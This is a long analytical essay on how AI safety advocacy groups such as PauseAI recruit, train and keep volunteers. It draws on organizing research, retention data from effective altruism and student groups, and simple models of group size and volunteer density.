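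If one in 200 of a volunteer's friends would come to a meeting anyway, and a personal request triples that rate, as personal emails roughly did for Han's pledge, then asking 50 friends would bring in half an additional person on average. She would also lose some goodwill with the 49 or so who said no, which people who remind their friends to vote rarely have to consider. Outvote's users texted about a quarter of the friends they had listed, and volunteers with a more awkward request would probably contact fewer.

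The content of the request may also cause problems. Magee describes an experiment in which Adam Seth Levine and Reuben Kline (2017) emailed 101,451 people about climate change. Some of the emails included a paragraph about the threat to the reader's own health or food supply. Those paragraphs made people more concerned about the climate, but the health warning reduced the number who signed a petition by 13 percent, and the food warning reduced it by 15 percent. Magee attributes this to frightened people becoming less generous with their time and money. A volunteer who tells her friends that AI could kill them might convince them and still make them less likely to help. However, those emails came from an organization, and a friend can stay to answer questions and offer something to do.

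Han's phone experiment applies better to local AI safety groups than the turnout trials do. The people she studied already supported the cause and had been to an event, and the callers asked them to give up time for another. Local AI groups have similar people on their attendance lists, though they may be less committed than members of a professional health campaign, and Han measured attendance at only one further event. If Magee's figures held, a chapter that called 100 past attendees and asked for their views would get about eleven of them to its next meeting, instead of one or two. At fifteen minutes a call, each additional attendee would take about two and a half hours of calling.

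## How do AI groups turn a newcomer into a regular volunteer?

Phoning past attendees may bring a few more of them to a chapter's next meeting, but the chapter then needs something for them to do. PauseAI has written guides for moving volunteers from a first call to a role of their own, and eventually to leading other people. Much of the advice resembles what researchers have seen in successful American associations, though chapters often set targets for other things.

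### From sign-up to first task

When someone applies to volunteer through PauseAI's website or Discord server, an automated message goes to an onboarding team, and a team member invites the newcomer to a one-to-one call. PauseAI then asks newcomers to join a local group, start one, or join a team that meets online. Someone in a city without a group must either start one, which is a lot to ask of a person who has just signed up, or work online with people they may never meet in person.

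Local organizers can recruit more directly. PauseAI advises them to find a partner before inviting friends and colleagues, because organizing is easier and more enjoyable with one. It also advises inviting people to a particular event. This makes sense because people can agree to "get involved" without doing anything, but an invitation for seven tomorrow evening makes them check whether they are free. PauseAI warns that when people can't find the group's table inside a building, "a surprising number of new members will just give up", and it suggests spending a dollar on a printed sign.

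In the one-to-one meeting that follows, the organizer explains the group's goals and proposes a role for the newcomer. The two should finish with clear responsibilities and a next step. If the newcomer is still vague about what she wants to do, PauseAI recommends another one-to-one.

This personal approach conflicts slightly with PauseAI's growth strategy, under which members should prefer public channels to direct messages so that anyone can help. Public channels make sense for sharing documents, but a newcomer may not want to ask a whole Discord server how to write to her member of parliament.

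One small chapter has found a gentler way to teach newcomers advocacy. In a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, PauseAI's funding appeal, a volunteer who had never done advocacy before recalls feeling "confused and demoralised". The chapter now gives volunteers sample emails to politicians and compares the replies they get. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting with a politician or talk it over with her afterwards. If she doesn't feel ready, someone else can go instead.

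A newcomer in this chapter can therefore take on as much as she can manage. Someone who had company at her first meeting can later accompany another beginner, so the chapter gains a person who can teach newcomers, in addition to the meeting itself. This is only one volunteer's account, but it is a good example of organizing in Han's sense.

### Roles, team meetings and evenings out

Han compared matched pairs of chapters in her 2014 book and found three ways of working. She told Good Authority that "lone wolves" try to build power through information, while mobilizers and organizers work through people. A retired engineer who writes careful responses to government consultations alone would be a lone wolf. He may well influence a policy, but when he stops, his chapter will be no stronger for his work.

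Han interviewed chapter leaders in one of the two associations, which she calls People for the Environment, about what they did to achieve their goals. She then compared the activities that leaders of low- and high-engagement chapters mentioned, according to *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*. In Newswise's *Expert Wellesley Political Scientist HahrieHan on Grassroots Organizing*, she concluded that the organizations with the most activism differed from the others in how they invested in members' "motivation, knowledge, and skills".

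PauseAI's advice on roles fits this fairly well. It wants each volunteer to have clear responsibilities and enjoy the work, so an organizer shouldn't ask someone who likes planning protests to write newspaper articles. Its sample list includes a media coordinator, a coalition builder, a specialist in contacting Congress and an events planner, and has a column for each volunteer's weekly hours. PauseAI Global, the federation's central organization, thinks people stay when they have "real ownership of clearly bounded work". It offers no figures to support this, though Han's findings make it plausible.

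All four sample roles deal mainly with people outside the group. The coalition builder and the events planner bring in new people, but none of the roles includes welcoming or training them. PauseAI offers the list only as an illustration and expects the organizer to hold one-to-one meetings. But if she does all the training herself, the group can train only as many people as she has time for. A group could add a fifth role for a volunteer who meets newcomers and checks in with them a month later.

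Team meetings give volunteers a regular reason to follow through. PauseAI suggests meeting weekly to monthly for about an hour. Everyone reports what they have done since the last meeting, the group discusses its priorities and upcoming events, and volunteers propose ideas. At the end, each person says what they will do before the next meeting. Between meetings, the organizer may text volunteers to ask how their tasks are going and whether they need help.

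Opening and closing rounds work best in a small group. If eight volunteers each speak for two minutes at the start of an hour-long meeting and two minutes at the end, the rounds take 32 minutes. With twenty volunteers, they take 80 minutes, which is longer than the meeting. A group that large probably needs to split into teams, so somebody else has to learn how to run a meeting.

PauseAI also tells organizers to agree in advance whether the group will make decisions unanimously, by majority vote or by leaving them to the person running the meeting. This could affect whether people come back, because a newcomer who spends twenty minutes suggesting ideas and then sees the organizer choose their own may reasonably conclude that the group wanted her labour but not her opinion.

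Groups use social events to build ties that may not form during tasks like stuffing envelopes. PauseAI recommends potlucks and game nights, as well as unstructured time at ordinary events for people to introduce themselves. It says a purely social evening may have no direct impact, but expects stronger bonds to make the group more effective in the long run. PauseAI UK held social events throughout its first year, including a launch party for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group credits such events with building a sense of community that keeps people active "for months and years".

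People who already feel at home in a group are the most likely to come to its parties. An environmental group Han studied got around this problem by pairing volunteers to write letters, so even someone who would never go to a party alone got to know one other member. PauseAI's letter-writing workshops could do the same, since volunteers spend twenty or thirty minutes drafting letters to newspapers and then comment on each other's work.

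### Founding a group in a new city

PauseAI Germany starts a new local group once it has found a leader, such as an existing volunteer. A full-time volunteer helps publicize the group's first event online and travels there to help with it. The national chapter then adds the group to its monthly call and to a table of performance indicators.

After that, the German chapter continues to help by offering meeting topics and activities to any group that wants them. Many groups prefer to try their own ideas, and when one works, others can copy it. The national chapter also tries to keep a group stable if its leader has to leave. This is sensible, because PauseAI Global says that in the early years some chapters and local groups ended when one or two main volunteers got busy or moved away.

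PauseAI US instead finds leaders by advertising for volunteers who know about AI governance and can run a local group for five to ten hours a week. In its call for applications, it welcomes both students with a few months of campus organizing and people with decades of campaign experience. Advertising can produce a capable leader quickly, even in a city where nobody has volunteered yet. But a leader recruited this way may know none of the group's members, while a German leader who came from the existing volunteers has at least met some of them.

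A new group also needs permission to use PauseAI's resources and appear on its website. The national chapter's leader or the global organizing director grants this permission under the federation's charter, which PauseAI Global (2026) adopted in March. Local groups can be quite informal, but to become a chapter, a group has to show that it can run sustained campaigns and maintain a core team.

The German procedure starts with a leader, while British organizers wait until a city has enough enthusiastic volunteers. *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010) gives some support to the German order. The study surveyed local groups and their leaders in the Sierra Club, a large American environmental organization, to find out why some groups were more effective than others, judged by public recognition, members' engagement and the development of leaders. Resources and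 favourable surroundings made a modest difference, but leadership practices explained far more of the variation.

The abstract of *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* reports that the more effective groups had more committed activists, built their organizational capacity, ran a strong programme of activities and had leaders who worked independently. *The Relationship of Leadership Quality to the Political Presence of Civic Associations*, a companion study of 226 local Sierra Club organizations by Han, Andrews and colleagues, found that groups with more skilled and committed leaders had a greater political presence.

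These findings suggest that a chapter should put time into its leaders even if it has little money, but they don't prove that good leadership made the groups effective. Talented people may prefer to join a group that is already doing well. One result is also nearly circular, because a group with many committed activists will almost inevitably score well on engagement. And the sample left out towns where nobody cared enough to start a Sierra Club group, so the study can't show that a gifted organizer would succeed in a town where nobody worries about AI.

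In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *What Makes Civic Associations Work*, Lisa Renstrom, a former president of the Sierra Club, calls the club's commitment to finding and training leaders within its grassroots structure "a monumental shift". PauseAI may have an advantage because it can make this a habit while its groups are new.

### The snowflake model

In Humans in Control's snowflake model, paid staff train the first volunteer leaders, who then build their own teams. The organization wants volunteers to have lasting relationships with their leaders and with the organization itself. It especially seeks people who can give time regularly and take charge of a team or project.

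Suppose an organizer trains five leaders, and each of them trains five more. The organizer has now reached 30 people but needs to stay in close touch with only the first five. If each of the 25 newer leaders then recruits a team of five volunteers, the total rises to 155. Holding a half-hour conversation with each of her five leaders every month would take the organizer two and a half hours, compared with more than 77 hours to talk to all 155 people herself.

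The total depends heavily on how many people each leader recruits. If everyone recruits three people instead of five, the two layers contain 3 + 9 = 12 leaders, and their teams add 27 volunteers, for a total of 39. Recruiting 40 percent fewer people at each step therefore makes the total about 75 percent smaller. Five is only an assumption, and an unpaid leader with a job and children may find it difficult to recruit even three.

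Departures also matter more the closer the person is to the organizer. If one of her first five leaders quits, she may lose touch with 31 of the 155 people: that leader, the five leaders below, and their 25 volunteers. She can reduce this risk by getting to know some of the second-layer leaders herself, though this uses up some of the time that the model saves.

McKenna and Han studied a much larger volunteer operation in *Groundbreakers*, their book on Barack Obama's presidential campaigns. According to its subtitle, given in New Books Network's *Hahrie Han, How Organizations Develop Activists*, 2.2 million volunteers transformed American campaigning. If each organizer reached 155 people, Obama would have needed about 14,000 organizers, probably more than any campaign could afford to pay, so many volunteers must have belonged to larger structures or helped only briefly.

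Obama's volunteers also had advantages that AI groups lack. They supported a famous candidate, the work was familiar, and everyone knew it would end on election day. Humans in Control has gained some of these advantages by organizing around the 2028 presidential election. But it must still persuade people to give up evenings for a policy that might not be adopted by any leading candidate. It also worries that in-person organizing could grow too slowly to matter by 2028, so it is building remote programmes alongside its local chapters.

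PauseAI has a similar idea, which it calls recursive organising. PauseAI Global tells chapter leaders to teach the people around them and help the best of them lead in turn, rather than do all the work themselves. It traces the approach to Ella Baker, though new leaders must accept PauseAI's demand for a pause before they start.

### What PauseCon taught, and what followed

PauseAI trains many of its organizers at PauseCon, a two- or three-day conference. According to PauseAI UK's *PauseCon London 2025*, the first one offered training in community building, social media strategy and digital organizing. Participants could try some of this immediately, because they also handed out flyers, recruited for the London chapter and held a protest.

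At the Brussels conference in February 2026, PauseAI offered workshops on campaign strategy, communications and community organizing. Participants made placards over the weekend, then took them to a demonstration outside the European Parliament. PauseAI returned to London in September with workshops on communicating catastrophic risk, building and sustaining local groups, and planning campaigns with other organizations. It also planned a canvassing session where people could practise talking to strangers. The event page for PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026* lists 107 attendees.

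The first two conferences seem to have led to several projects. PauseAI UK says that German volunteers left London with "renewed purpose" and then collected about 150 professors' signatures on a public statement. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, decided to start and fund the Brussels conference. People who attended that conference founded the Belgian chapter and launched what PauseAI describes as the largest AI safety events in Czechia that year. Others began exploring lawsuits against governments for neglecting AI risk, and several met their members of the European Parliament.

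About 140 people attended the first two conferences, counting people twice if they went to both. PauseAI has named only a handful of projects and hasn't said what the other attendees did. A new national chapter could justify the cost of a conference even if most participants did nothing afterwards. But the people PauseAI names weren't all beginners. Germany already had a chapter before the London conference, and hardly any new volunteers could pay for an international event. The successes PauseAI reports are better evidence that PauseCon helps keen people find projects and collaborators than that it turns newcomers into organizers.

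PauseAI US, a separate organization, held its own conference in Washington in April 2026. As with all these events, the organizers had to choose how much to do for volunteers and how much to let them practice doing themselves. The organizing director, Felix De Simone, arranged meetings with congressional staff for at least sixty volunteers. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant who greatly admired the event regrets getting little practice at arranging meetings, which felt like one of the hardest steps, but still thinks De Simone was right to arrange them. He probably got far more people into congressional offices than would have managed it alone, but some of them may need his help again next time.

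Participants learned from each other. One local organizer described talking to people waiting in line at a music festival, and others immediately began planning to do the same. Another had contacted his representative's office for weeks until he won it over. Volunteers can use these skills where they live, and may be more willing to try them after meeting someone who has.

### What the targets reward

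Numerical targets are usually associated with mobilizing. In its account of Han's book, Commons Library lists petition signatures and emails to politicians as typical goals for mobilizers, and says that mobilizers invest in membership while organizers invest in members. AI groups set many targets of this kind, such as the letters, phone calls and newspaper pieces in PauseAI's sample plan. PauseAI US expects its local leaders to gather petition signatures, according to the volunteer listing *Local Group Leader*. In a campaign about AI and jobs, the French chapter's supporters sent an estimated 1,000 or more emails to politicians and other decision-makers.

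PauseAI Global wants large numbers of people involved because, it argues, politicians won't act on AI until they can see that voters care. It says politicians judge messages from the public mainly by how many arrive and how much commitment they seem to show. On this view, a thousand clumsy letters are useful because each comes from someone who took the time to find out whom to write to and think about what to say.

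Activoice, PauseAI's one-minute email tool, reduces the work of emailing politicians, since each chapter supplies its own list of them. It probably increases the number of emails, but each one is weaker evidence of the sender's commitment. PauseAI's writing workshops require more commitment but will produce fewer letters.

A target can make the better organizer look worse. Suppose one chapter gets 500 people to send an email and never hears from them again. Another holds workshops where twenty people write letters, and four of them later run workshops themselves. The first chapter scores twenty-five times higher if the federation counts emails and letters. Counting people who have led something for the first time would give the second chapter four and the first none.

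Both chapters could be useful. Han's high-engagement chapters mobilized as well as organized, and the first chapter now has 500 people it can invite to a meeting. A problem arises if a leader with one free evening a week spends it collecting another fifty signatures, because her national chapter will see that number, instead of phoning people who signed last month.

Counting groups has a similar weakness. PauseAI US hoped to grow from about 30 local groups to about 75 during 2026, which means founding nearly one a week. A group whose leader leaves after two meetings could still count towards that target unless someone removes it from the list. The German chapter's full-time volunteer would struggle to travel to that many first events, so such a target may push an organization to recruit leaders by advertisement and give each one less help.

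Some groups set standards that reward organizing. PauseAI's charter requires a group to have a lasting core team before it can become a chapter. Humans in Control plans to judge itself by whether volunteers stay involved, take on real responsibility and build teams that continue "without close staff direction". These outcomes are harder to count than emails, but an organization could record who led each meeting and how many groups met in a month when no staff member contacted them.

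PauseAI is setting up a database that will log its contacts with people and their responses. If chapters also use it to record who ran an event or trained somebody else, PauseAI could trace how a volunteer went from first emailing a politician to leading her own team. The database will mainly help chapters collect more emails and signatures if those are all they enter.

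## Are AI groups keeping the people they recruit?

No advocacy group working on AI risk appears to have published a retention rate. PauseAI claims that the people it recruits through organizers who train other organizers "tend to stay", but it gives no figure. It was unlikely to have one, since its first participation figures date from 2026 and counted emails, not people who came back. Its database may eventually show how long volunteers stay. Humans in Control, then less than a year old, said it was too early to judge.

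PauseAI UK has come closest to counting active volunteers. When a commenter asked how many dedicated volunteers it had, it estimated that about 20 people spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. These rough estimates cover a single date, so they don't show whether the group has kept the same 100 people for two years or replaces most of them every few months.

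### What student groups have counted

University groups publish more, probably because they run courses with a fixed start and end, so they can easily count who is left. The most detailed figures come from Yixiong and Parv's *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, which covers Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative in Atlanta. The group's introductory course in 2024–25 had 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Yixiong and Parv estimate that fewer than 20 percent of these students become engaged members, but that more than 90 percent of the group's organizers and engaged members once took the course.

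The two estimates are compatible. If 100 students take the course and 18 become engaged, and two people join without taking it, the group has 20 engaged members. Former students make up 90 percent of them, even though 82 of the 100 students left. An organizer who asked only those 20 members how they got involved would think the course was excellent at keeping people.

The *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, published a year later, reports that by the end of the courses, policy cohorts had about 85 percent as many people as at the start, and technical cohorts about 50 percent. The organizers plan to favour in-person cohorts because engagement seems easier to maintain there. Their figures don't obviously support this, since about 63 percent of the policy students took part online, compared with 38 percent of the technical students. However, the policy course accepted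 only 36 percent of applicants, while the technical course accepted 53 percent, so the policy students may have been keener.

Retention was much worse in the groups where students worked through a demanding technical curriculum and got mentoring only if they asked for it. In the spring of 2025, Yixiong and Parv reported that eight people had joined and that most planned to become full-time safety researchers. By a year later, about 40 people had taken part, but only two still worked with the Initiative. Some of the others may be doing research elsewhere, which the organizers would consider a success. The organizers blamed the lack of contact and replaced the groups with two- to three-hour workshops.

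They also call one-to-one meetings "probably your most underused tool". Their evidence is three success stories, including a student who became an organizer soon after a dinner with one of the directors and is now chief of staff at METR, which evaluates AI systems. But the leaders hold about four one-to-ones with new people every week, or around 120 over a thirty-week academic year, and don't say what happened to everyone else. They advise spending the most time on people who already seem exceptional. Those people would probably stay longer than average even without one-to-ones.

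Other student programmes provide little evidence on retention. HAIST and MAIA's *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports "poor retention" in the MIT programmes, perhaps because they started too late in the semester. AIS Collab Germany, which ran discussion groups in 2023 and 2024, reported that around half its participants stayed engaged throughout.

The figure for selective fellowships is higher. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* examined more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships that can lead directly to a job and found that about 80 percent of alumni still worked in AI safety. This figure is preliminary and has little bearing on local groups, since many of these fellows had probably chosen their career before they applied.

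### How many people leave effective altruism?

AI groups recruit from the effective altruism (EA) community, which has studied its own retention for longer than they have. Its estimates vary widely. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* alone gives three estimates of the share of people still involved after four or five years: about 16, 60 and 74 percent.

The lowest estimate comes from matching email addresses across different years of the community's survey. It is surely too low, because someone who changes address or declines to give one looks like a dropout. It also covers two or three years, not four or five. Rethink Priorities got the 60 percent estimate by comparing the number of people who took an early survey with the number who later said they had joined by that year. About 1,500 people answered in 2014, and 885 people in the 2018 survey said they had joined in 2014 or before. But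 some of the 885 may not have answered in 2014, and counting them hides the loss of an equal number of people who did.

The 74 percent comes from Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income. It estimated that 5.8 percent of members stopped donating each year, including those who went silent. Rethink Priorities assumed that this rate would stay constant, which leaves 0.942⁵, or 74 percent, after five years, a figure it thought was probably too high.

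For *More empirical data on value drift*, Todd (2020) and his colleagues went through the names of 69 people on the list for a 2014 weekend retreat and judged that about ten had dropped out six years later. Only one of the 24 speakers had dropped out, compared with about 20 percent of the other guests. From this and other small samples, Todd guessed that 10 percent of the most engaged and socially integrated people would leave or become less involved within five years, as would 40 percent of people who had taken the giving pledge but were not otherwise very involved.

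Todd expected social integration to be the most important factor, but he didn't measure anyone's friendships. Organizers presumably chose the speakers because they were already committed, and many worked for EA organizations. He also counted people as dropouts only if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working on problems it considers important. A PauseAI volunteer who stopped attending meetings and took a job in AI policy would not count as a dropout, though her chapter would still have to replace her.

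The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the community's main conferences, found that its retention estimate depended heavily on how it searched for people. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* (CEA, 2021) began with 129 people who had attended an online conference in 2020 and said they worked for an EA organization. An automatic comparison of records found that 70 percent had used CEA's services again or answered the EA Survey. A CEA employee then looked up the other 39 by hand. Sixteen still had the same job, eight were people the employee knew to be involved, five had moved to similar work, and only six seemed to have left. Three others had never been staff, and the employee could not trace the last one. The manual search raised the retention estimate from 70 to 95.3 percent.

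| People followed | Period | Share still involved | How they were traced | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents who gave an email address | 3 years | 15% | Same address in a later survey | Rethink Priorities |
| Survey respondents | 4 years | About 60% | Comparing numbers by year of joining | Rethink Priorities |
| Giving What We Can members | 5 years | About 74% | One year's losses, extrapolated | Rethink Priorities |
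| Guests at a 2014 retreat | 6 years | About 86% | Colleagues' knowledge and records | Todd |
| Staff of EA organizations | 1 year | 95.3% | Records, then a search by hand | CEA |

The highest figure is for people who would lose a salary by leaving, so it is the least relevant to a volunteer group. EA's local meetups are a closer comparison. Of the about 1,300 people in London's attendance records for 2016 to 2018, roughly 75 percent came to only one event and 10 percent came to four or more. The 75 percent is close to the 70 percent who came only once in McKenna's study of American civic organizations.

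Comparisons with other movements are even rougher. *Retention in EA* puts the five-year dropout rate at 54 percent for the most involved teenagers in Southern Baptist youth groups. For vegetarians, the author gave a five-year range of 53 to 77 percent in reply to a reader, explaining that the 14 to 26 percent in the summary table were annual rates entered by mistake. For Freedom Summer, the post cites McAdam's finding that 48 percent of volunteers were active in some movement twenty years later, compared with 33 percent of those who had withdrawn. AI groups can be useful without keeping people that long, but most can't yet say which people stayed for even a year.

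### Who is missing from the surveys

Surveys of the EA community suggest that relationships are important for retention. In 2019, about 1,750 respondents chose up to three things that kept them involved. Personal contacts were the most common choice, at 43 percent, followed by local groups at 27 percent. The blog Slate Star Codex came third at 21 percent, so reading alone seems to keep some people interested. Friends and community were also the most common reason for staying in the interviews reported in *Retention in EA*.

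But the 2019 survey only includes people who were still involved enough to answer it. Suppose 100 people make friends in a local group, another 100 don't, and 50 people from each set leave. The friendships made no difference to how many people stayed. Yet half of those who remain have friends in the group, and many of them will sincerely say they stayed because of those friends.

People on the edge of the community are largely missing from the data too. *EA Survey 2020* had very few respondents who reported the lowest level of engagement. That year, 69 percent of highly engaged respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 31 percent of less engaged ones. Local groups may make people more engaged, or engaged people may be more likely to join. Some less engaged respondents also had no group nearby.

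Asking people whether they expect to stay involved doesn't solve the problem. In the *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss), 84.1 percent of respondents thought they would probably still be involved in three years, and only 5.1 percent thought they probably wouldn't. Sleegers and Moss warn that people likely to leave may be less likely to take the survey. Those who do take it may be too optimistic, like the Georgia Tech students who planned research careers.

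The Baptist study has the same flaw in a more extreme form. The researcher found participants through church mailing lists and Facebook groups, so young people who had cut all contact with their church were unlikely to see the questionnaire. An AI group would repeat the mistake if it surveyed its Discord server about why people stay. It would do better to contact everyone on last year's attendance list.

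A chapter must also decide how to count people it can't reach. If it had 50 active volunteers a year ago and finds that 20 are still active, 15 have stopped, and 15 don't reply, its retention is between 40 and 70 percent. Leaving out those who don't reply would give 57 percent (20 out of 35), which is probably too high, since people who have lost interest are less likely to reply. A reader of *Estimates of highly engaged EA retention* asked how its unclear cases had been counted, which is worth asking about any retention figure.

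### How retention determines a group's size

A group's size depends on how many people it recruits and how long they stay. Suppose a chapter recruits g people a month, and a share s of its active volunteers is still active a month later. If it has A active volunteers now, next month it will have sA + g. The number stops changing when recruits exactly replace the people who leave:

g = (1 − s)A, so A = g / (1 − s).

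A chapter that recruits 20 people a month and retains 80 percent of its active members each month settles at 20 / 0.2 = 100 active members. With 90 percent retention, it settles at 20 / 0.1 = 200. Raising retention from 80 to 90 percent therefore has the same effect on the chapter's size as doubling recruitment, because it halves the share who leave each month. It has an even larger effect on the number of experienced members. After a year at 80 percent retention, about 7 percent (0.8¹²) of a monthly cohort remains, or one or two of the 20 recruits. At 90 percent, about 28 percent (0.9¹²) remains, or five or six recruits.

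Members also recruit. If each active member brings in f new people a month on top of the original 20, the total becomes g / (1 − s − f). Even a small f matters when retention is high. If each member recruits one person every twenty months (f = 0.05), the two chapters settle at about 133 and 400 active members.

| Monthly retention | Recruits per member per month | Active after one year, starting from none | Eventual total |
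|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 93 | 100 |
| 90% | 0 | 144 | 200 |
| 80% | 0.05 | 114 | 133 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 184 | 400 |

The chapter that levels off at 400 members has fewer than 200 after a year and takes almost four years to pass 360. By then, its members may well have run out of friends to ask. If s and f add up to 1 or more, the formula no longer gives a total, because members replace themselves and the chapter keeps growing. No real group can grow forever, so the formula is more useful for comparing small changes than for predicting how big a chapter will get.

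### Most people leave early

The formula also unrealistically assumes that a newcomer is as likely to leave next month as someone who has been coming for two years. Todd expected the dropout rate in years five to ten to be 50 to 75 percent of the rate in the first five, and meetups seem to lose most people after a single visit.

The matched email addresses show a similar pattern. Of the people who gave an address in the 2017 survey, 27 percent reappeared a year later. If only 27 percent of those remaining had returned each year, 2 percent would be left after three years. But 15 percent of the 2015 respondents reappeared after three years, almost as many as the 16 percent who reappeared after two. The 2015 and 2017 respondents are different sets of people, and many of the missing had only changed their address or skipped a survey, but the rate of loss was clearly not constant.

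Suppose a chapter recruits 20 people a month, of whom 14 come once and never return and six become regulars. If 95 percent of regulars stay from each month to the next, the chapter will settle at 14 first-timers plus 6 / 0.05 = 120 regulars, or 134 people. An organizer who looked only at the first cohort would see fewer than six of the 20 come back the next month. If she put that rate into the formula, she would expect a chapter of only 28 people and might give up.

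Once the chapter has settled, its overall monthly retention is 85 percent, even though 70 percent of newcomers leave after one visit. If the chapter stopped recruiting, overall retention would rise to 95 percent, since only regulars would be left. A surge of sign-ups like the one in September 2026 would lower overall retention, even if newcomers and regulars each stayed at the same rates as before. Organizers should therefore track each month's newcomers separately.

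A more general version of the formula avoids the problem. The number of active people equals monthly recruits multiplied by the average number of months they stay active. In this example, 70 percent stay for one month and 30 percent for an average of twenty, so the overall average is 6.7 months, and 20 × 6.7 is again 134. The chapter could grow to 172 by persuading eight newcomers a month instead of six to become regulars, or to 164 by raising the regulars' monthly retention from 95 to 96 percent. Persuading more newcomers may be easier, since it could take only two extra phone calls a month to the right people.

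### What a group should record

To track its newcomers, a chapter needs a list of everyone who signs up or attends, with the date and how they heard of the chapter. It should then record each meeting they attend, each task they do, and any one-to-one meeting they have or role they take on. PauseAI UK has launched a platform called Catalyse, where volunteers choose from a set of actions and can move on to bigger projects. If the platform keeps a dated record of what each person does, much of this tracking could be automatic.

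The chapter also needs to define "active" in advance. "Took part in at least one meeting or task in the past three months" would work for most groups. A looser definition, such as still being on the mailing list, would make almost any group look successful. The chapter should also record the events it held, because members may take part less when there are fewer events to attend. PauseAI UK says its February 2025 protest was small because the main organizer was busy and put much less work into it. The low turnout therefore doesn't mean that members had lost interest.

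The chapter can then report what share of each month's newcomers were active after one, three, six and twelve months. It should keep people who moved away in the total and note where they went, to distinguish a student who left for a safety job from one who lost interest. Todd's ideal study would go further by choosing people in advance, recording whatever might predict their leaving, and searching hard for all of them five years later. A chapter could begin by asking newcomers how many members they would call friends, then asking again at three months, before it knows who will stay.

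Small chapters will have to combine their records to detect changes in retention. CEA calculated that it would need 185 people to detect a fall in annual retention from 95 to 90 percent, even though twice as many people would be leaving. That assumes the 95 percent is exact. If it is also estimated from a sample, each year's sample needs about 435 people.

### Testing one-to-one meetings

Even perfect records can't show whether one-to-one meetings keep people involved, because organizers prefer to meet the keenest newcomers. Several chapters could test this by randomly choosing half of each week's newcomers and offering them a one-to-one within two weeks. The others would get the usual welcome message and invitations. If an organizer is unwilling to leave someone's meeting to chance, she should exclude that person from the trial before the draw. Friends who sign up together should be assigned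 to the same group, because they would otherwise tell each other what they were offered.

Six months later, the chapters would count how many people in each half were active, including those who turned down the meeting or didn't show up for it. Leaving them out would bring back the selection effect. Ideally, someone who doesn't know who was offered a meeting would do the counting.

If the offer of a meeting raised retention from 30 to 45 percent, the trial would need about 163 people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. But some people will refuse. If 60 percent accept, and the meeting adds 15 points for those who do, the difference between the halves shrinks to 9 points and the trial would need about 437 people in each half. PauseAI had about 200 applicants a month in mid-2026, so it could enrol enough people in four or five months. The roughly 262 meetings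 would take about 131 hours at half an hour each, shared among the chapters.

Organizers who believe in one-to-ones may feel uneasy about withholding them. But PauseAI says newcomers are already arriving faster than it can take them in, so some will miss out anyway. A lottery is at least as fair as calling whoever seems most impressive, and those who miss out could have their one-to-one after the six months, if they are still around.

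## What limits small and scattered groups?

A trial of one-to-one meetings requires every newcomer to live near someone who can hold one, and many don't. Much of the research on social ties comes from places where potential activists already lived close together. The Hong Kong students shared courses, and SNCC's organizers in Mississippi relied on networks that local leaders had spent years building. Someone in a mid-sized city who worries about AI may not know anyone else there who does.

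### Five people in a city of a million

Suppose a group needs five active volunteers, so that a meeting can still go ahead when two of them are away. If active volunteers live scattered at random, at a density of one per 500,000 people, a city of a million will have two on average. Some cities of that size will have none, and a few will have five or more. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting rare and independent events, gives the chance of finding exactly k volunteers when the average is λ:

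P(k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

The table applies it to a city of a million at two densities.

| Active volunteers in the city | One per 500,000 people (λ = 2) | One per 100,000 people (λ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 18.0% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 9.0% | 1.9% |
| Five or more | 5.3% | 97.1% |

The last row is 100 percent minus the other rows. In a country with twenty such cities, about one would have enough people for a group at the lower density, and about nineteen would at the higher density. Five times as many volunteers therefore produces far more than five times as many groups.

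PauseAI UK's density seems to be below even the lower of the two. It has about 100 reliable attendees in a population of about 69 million, or one per 690,000 people. At that density, a British city of a million would have less than a 2 percent chance of containing five of them. London, with about nine million people, would have 13 on average and almost certainly at least five.

*AI safety needs a different kind of movement* reports that a little over 1,000 people had committed to join a march on Washington. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, will hold the march only if 100,000 people sign up. A thousand people is roughly one per 340,000 Americans, though committing to a march is much easier than volunteering. If 100,000 people did sign up, a city of a million would have nearly 300 of them on average, and a local group could succeed even if only one in thirty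 became active.

Volunteers are spread unevenly, probably clustering in capitals, university towns and cities with technology companies. Suppose half the cities of a million have an average of 3.6 volunteers and the other half have 0.4, which keeps the overall average at two. The chance of finding five or more is then about 29 percent in the cities with the higher average and almost zero in the others. This clustering nearly triples the number of cities that can support a group, but makes a volunteer in one of the other cities even more likely to be alone.

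Organizers could respond by forming regional hubs. At the lower density, three neighbouring cities of a million people each would have an average of six volunteers in total, and a 71 percent chance of having at least five. But a volunteer who has to travel ninety minutes by train probably won't come every week, and people need repeated contact to become friends. A hub might work best if it met in person once a month and held calls in between.

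Rivalry between organizations makes the problem worse. According to *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, PauseAI and PauseAI US had "recently split acrimoniously". The blogger sides with PauseAI but says Americans could still join PauseAI US, try a smaller group, or ask PauseAI about its plans to expand into the United States. A small city may not have enough volunteers for all these choices. At an average of one volunteer per 100,000 people, a single organization in a city of a million would have a 97 percent chance of having at least five volunteers. If volunteers divided equally between two organizations that didn't cooperate, the chance for each would fall to 56 percent.

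### Can people meet online instead?

Online groups avoid the density problem because the 100 reliable people in Britain could form twelve teams of about eight, wherever they lived. Online groups might also suit people who would never join a march. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Holly Elmore has said that PauseAI US's protests are often very small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

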